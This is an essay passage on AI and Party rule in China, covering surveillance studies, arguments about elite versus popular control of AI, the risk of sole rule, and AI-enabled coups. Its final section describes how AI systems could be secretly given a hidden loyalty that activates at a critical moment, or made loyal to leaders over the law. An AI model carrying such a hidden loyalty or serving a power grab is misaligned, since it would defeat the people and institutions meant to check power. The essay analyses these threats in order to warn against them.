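There is some evidence that AI already helps the Party against resistance at home. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China. They took cases of unrest between 2014 and 2020 (9,267 in total, according to ScienceBlog) from a database of news reports and matched them with nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019.

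The four economists used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest on purchases of facial-recognition AI, because rain keeps people off the streets but has no obvious effect on police budgets. Simply comparing places with and without cameras would mislead, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for the police. The economists found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that weather suited to protests produced less unrest where the authorities had already bought more of it.

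The contracts also helped the companies that won them, which went on to develop more software for both private customers and the government. MIT News quotes the economists' conclusion that "AI innovation entrenches the regime", while the regime's spending stimulates more innovation. Many economists had instead expected autocracies to fall behind in technology, reasoning that inventors need freedom.

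The study relies on news reports, which miss protests that censors hide. If places with more cameras also have stricter censors, some of the apparent effect could come from unreported protests. The study also measures how often people protest, not whether they have come to accept the government. In November 2022 people protested against zero Covid in Shanghai and Beijing, among the most closely watched cities in the world. The police then traced many of them through cameras and phones, which may have discouraged more protests.

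If facial recognition had stopped people from gathering to protest against zero Covid, the leaders would have missed a warning that their own officials did not give them, and the policy might have lasted longer. AI that makes the Party safer can therefore make it slower to correct its mistakes, and a leadership that cares about results should count that as a disadvantage.

### The argument from a milder elite

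Some people may draw a reassuring conclusion from the research on Chinese opinion. If the Chinese public is more nationalist and less liberal than the people who govern it, advanced AI might be in better hands with the Party than with elected politicians who had to please that public. The argument needs four premises:

- The leaders are less dogmatic and more liberal than the public.
- They act on these milder views when they make decisions about AI.
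- Popular rule would put the public's present opinions into AI.
- Future leaders will be as mild as the present ones.

There is little evidence that leaders are milder than the public. Ji and Jiang's surveys found that Party members were more liberal than the public, but Wu's found them more authoritarian about the political system, and nobody has surveyed the Politburo. The public even looks milder than the elite on the presidential term limit, which bears directly on lock-in. In Nicholson and Huang's list experiment, only a minority of respondents seemed to support ending the limit, although the legislature had voted almost unanimously to end it. The estimate is rough and the legislators had no real choice, but the comparison doesn't support the claim that leaders are milder.

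Leaders' moderate views would matter only if they affected decisions. A Politburo member may privately favour independent courts, but he can't say so without risking his career, so his view doesn't affect how the police use AI. When the leaders have had to choose between openness and the Party's control, as in the rules for chatbots, they have chosen control.

Democracies do not always follow present opinion, so popular rule would not simply copy it into AI. Taiwan, which a Leninist-style party also once ruled, is a useful comparison. In 2017 its constitutional court ruled that same-sex couples must be able to marry. In a referendum the next year, about 72 percent of voters wanted the civil code to reserve marriage for a man and a woman, so the legislature obeyed the court through a separate law in 2019. Government polls then showed support for same-sex marriage rising from 37 percent in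 2018 to more than 60 percent by 2021. In this case an elite was more tolerant than the public, and it prevailed. But voters could still have voted out the legislators who passed the law, and they had the chance to see its effects and change their minds.

The Party also helps shape Chinese public opinion. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students at two Beijing universities free software to bypass censorship. The software alone had little effect, because most students didn't look for foreign political news. Students whom the researchers also encouraged for a few months to read such news kept reading it afterwards and came to trust the government less. Anyone who cites the public's nationalism as a reason to keep the Party in charge of AI is therefore relying on opinions that might be different if the Party didn't control the news.

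The premise about future leaders is the weakest, since nobody knows who will follow Xi. The average views of today's elite are a poor basis for predicting what one leader will believe in 2045.

### One ruler or seven

Critics of the argument say that how few people hold power matters more than the elite's average outlook. Suppose, for illustration, that any given leader has a 10 percent chance of being dogmatic. With five sole rulers in a row, the chance that at least one is dogmatic is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

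Now suppose that a committee of seven decides by majority. Four members would have to be dogmatic at once:

P = Σ (k = 4 to 7) C(7, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0027

Here C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from seven. Over five successive committees, the chance that at least one has a dogmatic majority is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)⁵, or about 1.4 percent. The average leader is equally mild in both cases, but sole rule is about thirty times as risky because there are no other members to outvote a dogmatic leader.

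The Standing Committee's seven members can correct for a dogmatic leader only if they are independent of one another, and the general secretary has come to choose his colleagues for their loyalty. In a hypothetical case where he fills the other six seats himself, each colleague would have an 80 percent chance of being dogmatic if he is, and about a 2 percent chance if he isn't. Each seat would still have a 10 percent chance of being held by a dogmatic member, but a dogmatic leader would almost always have a dogmatic majority.

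| Who decides about AI | Risk in one term | Risk over five |
|---|---|---|
| A sole ruler | 10% | 41% |
| Seven independent members, by majority | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Seven members by majority, six of them picked by the leader | 9.8% | 40% |
| One of seven members, who runs AI alone | 10% | 41% |

The last line resembles Hu Jintao's Standing Committee as Susan Shirk describes it. A committee of seven provides no protection if only one member decides about AI.

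A ruler's outlook can also depend on his predecessor's. If every ruler picked an heir with exactly his own outlook, the chance of at least one dogmatic ruler among the five would fall from 41 percent to 10 percent. But if one were dogmatic, all five would be, and none would change course as Deng did when he reversed many of Mao's policies. Timing also matters if AI can make a ruler's values permanent. A dogmatic ruler who came to power before that was possible might do terrible harm, but his successors could repair it. If he were in power when it became possible, he could fix his values in place even if later leaders would have rejected them.

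Majority voting reduces the risk of dogmatic rule only when most people are not dogmatic. If 60 percent of potential members were dogmatic, a seven-member committee would have a dogmatic majority 71 percent of the time, compared with a 60 percent chance that a single ruler would be dogmatic. If a whole country voted and the same share were dogmatic, a dogmatic majority would be practically certain. The argument for rule by a milder elite would therefore be strong if most Chinese citizens were dogmatic and the leaders were not, but no survey has shown this. Because majorities can be dogmatic, democracies also rely on courts, rights and repeated elections that let people reverse a mistake.

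The 10 percent may also be too low for people who reach the top. Drawing on personality research, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020) that people with the "dark" traits of narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism are drawn to power and do well in ruthless contests for it. They cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples of the harm that can follow, and propose research into tests of character that candidates could not fake. Their diagnoses of dead dictators rest on biographies, and they offer no evidence about China's present leaders. But surveys about courts or women's rights don't measure malevolence, which is a different danger from dogmatism because a malevolent ruler may drop any doctrine that gets in his way.

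### The "diversity of civilizations"

The Chinese leadership says it does not want to impose values on anyone. In March 2023 Xi launched a Global Civilization Initiative, in which he asked countries to respect the "diversity of civilizations" and not to impose their values or political models on others. In his AI governance initiative of the same year, he asked companies that supply AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to.

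China has since built an institution that could apply these ideas. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). It will be an independent intergovernmental body based there. Xinhua (2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*) reports that its aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, and Arab48, an Arabic news site, also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil. Autocratic governments will be comfortable in the organization, but its founders also include Brazil and Indonesia,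 which hold competitive elections.

On a friendly reading, this shows restraint. A leadership that wanted to convert the world to its doctrine would be unlikely to found an organisation on the principle that each country keeps its own. The principle also guards against global lock-in, because countries with different values would continue to exist side by side and people could compare them.

But the diversity Xi describes is between states, and he leaves each government to decide what its civilization values. The Party allows much less diversity inside China. In 2020, for example, the authorities in Inner Mongolia replaced Mongolian with Mandarin in several school subjects, despite large protests by parents. Caplan thinks comparison with freer countries wears totalitarian regimes down, and that comparison becomes harder to make if outsiders may not criticise how a government treats its own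 people. Leaving values to each government stops one doctrine from covering the world, but it could also help many separate rulers stay in power.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists as the "AI-tocracy" study, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of unrest. It found no such pattern for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technologies. The Chinese government may not want to export its ideology, and the companies may just sell to whoever will pay. Even so, the buyers get a tool that protects whoever is in power, without criticism of their human rights records.

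Restraint would be more convincing if the leadership had to give something up for it. For instance, the organisation could let independent researchers examine how its members, including China, use AI on their own citizens, and publish what they find. Its reported aims don't provide for this. So far, the principle is better explained as a way to protect rulers, although smaller countries also have good reasons to want a say in rules that American companies would otherwise write for them.

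### The same danger in democracies

A few people could also gain control of powerful AI in a country without a Communist Party. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar name the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and warn that they could succeed even in established democracies. Rulers have always needed other people to fight and administer for them, and those people can refuse. That check would disappear if AI systems did this work better than people.

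Soldiers have resisted orders under both authoritarian and democratic governments. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded a group army near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The Party jailed him and found other commanders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of them were deliberately slow to carry out their orders, and legislators got in and voted the decree down within hours. The constitutional court later removed Yoon from office. Machines built to obey him might have cleared the building before the vote.

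Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make such plots easier. Those in charge could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system during development, so that it behaves normally until the critical moment. And a few people could keep the most capable systems for planning, weapons or cyberattacks to themselves. The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) adds a slower route, in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances without staging a coup.

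Chinese law already makes the armed forces answer to the Party, so an AI army loyal to Xi through the military commission he chairs would break no law. In a democracy the same arrangement would be illegal, and judges, journalists and opposition parties would have a chance to expose it if they found out in time. But if a company secretly trained its models to favour its chief executive, voters might know as little about it as Chinese citizens know about the Politburo's debates.

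Economic power is still widely spread. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1 percent. She thinks advanced AI could change that, and her worry applies to an American company as much as to the Chinese state. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights work against this concentration, because other governments and companies can run the models too.
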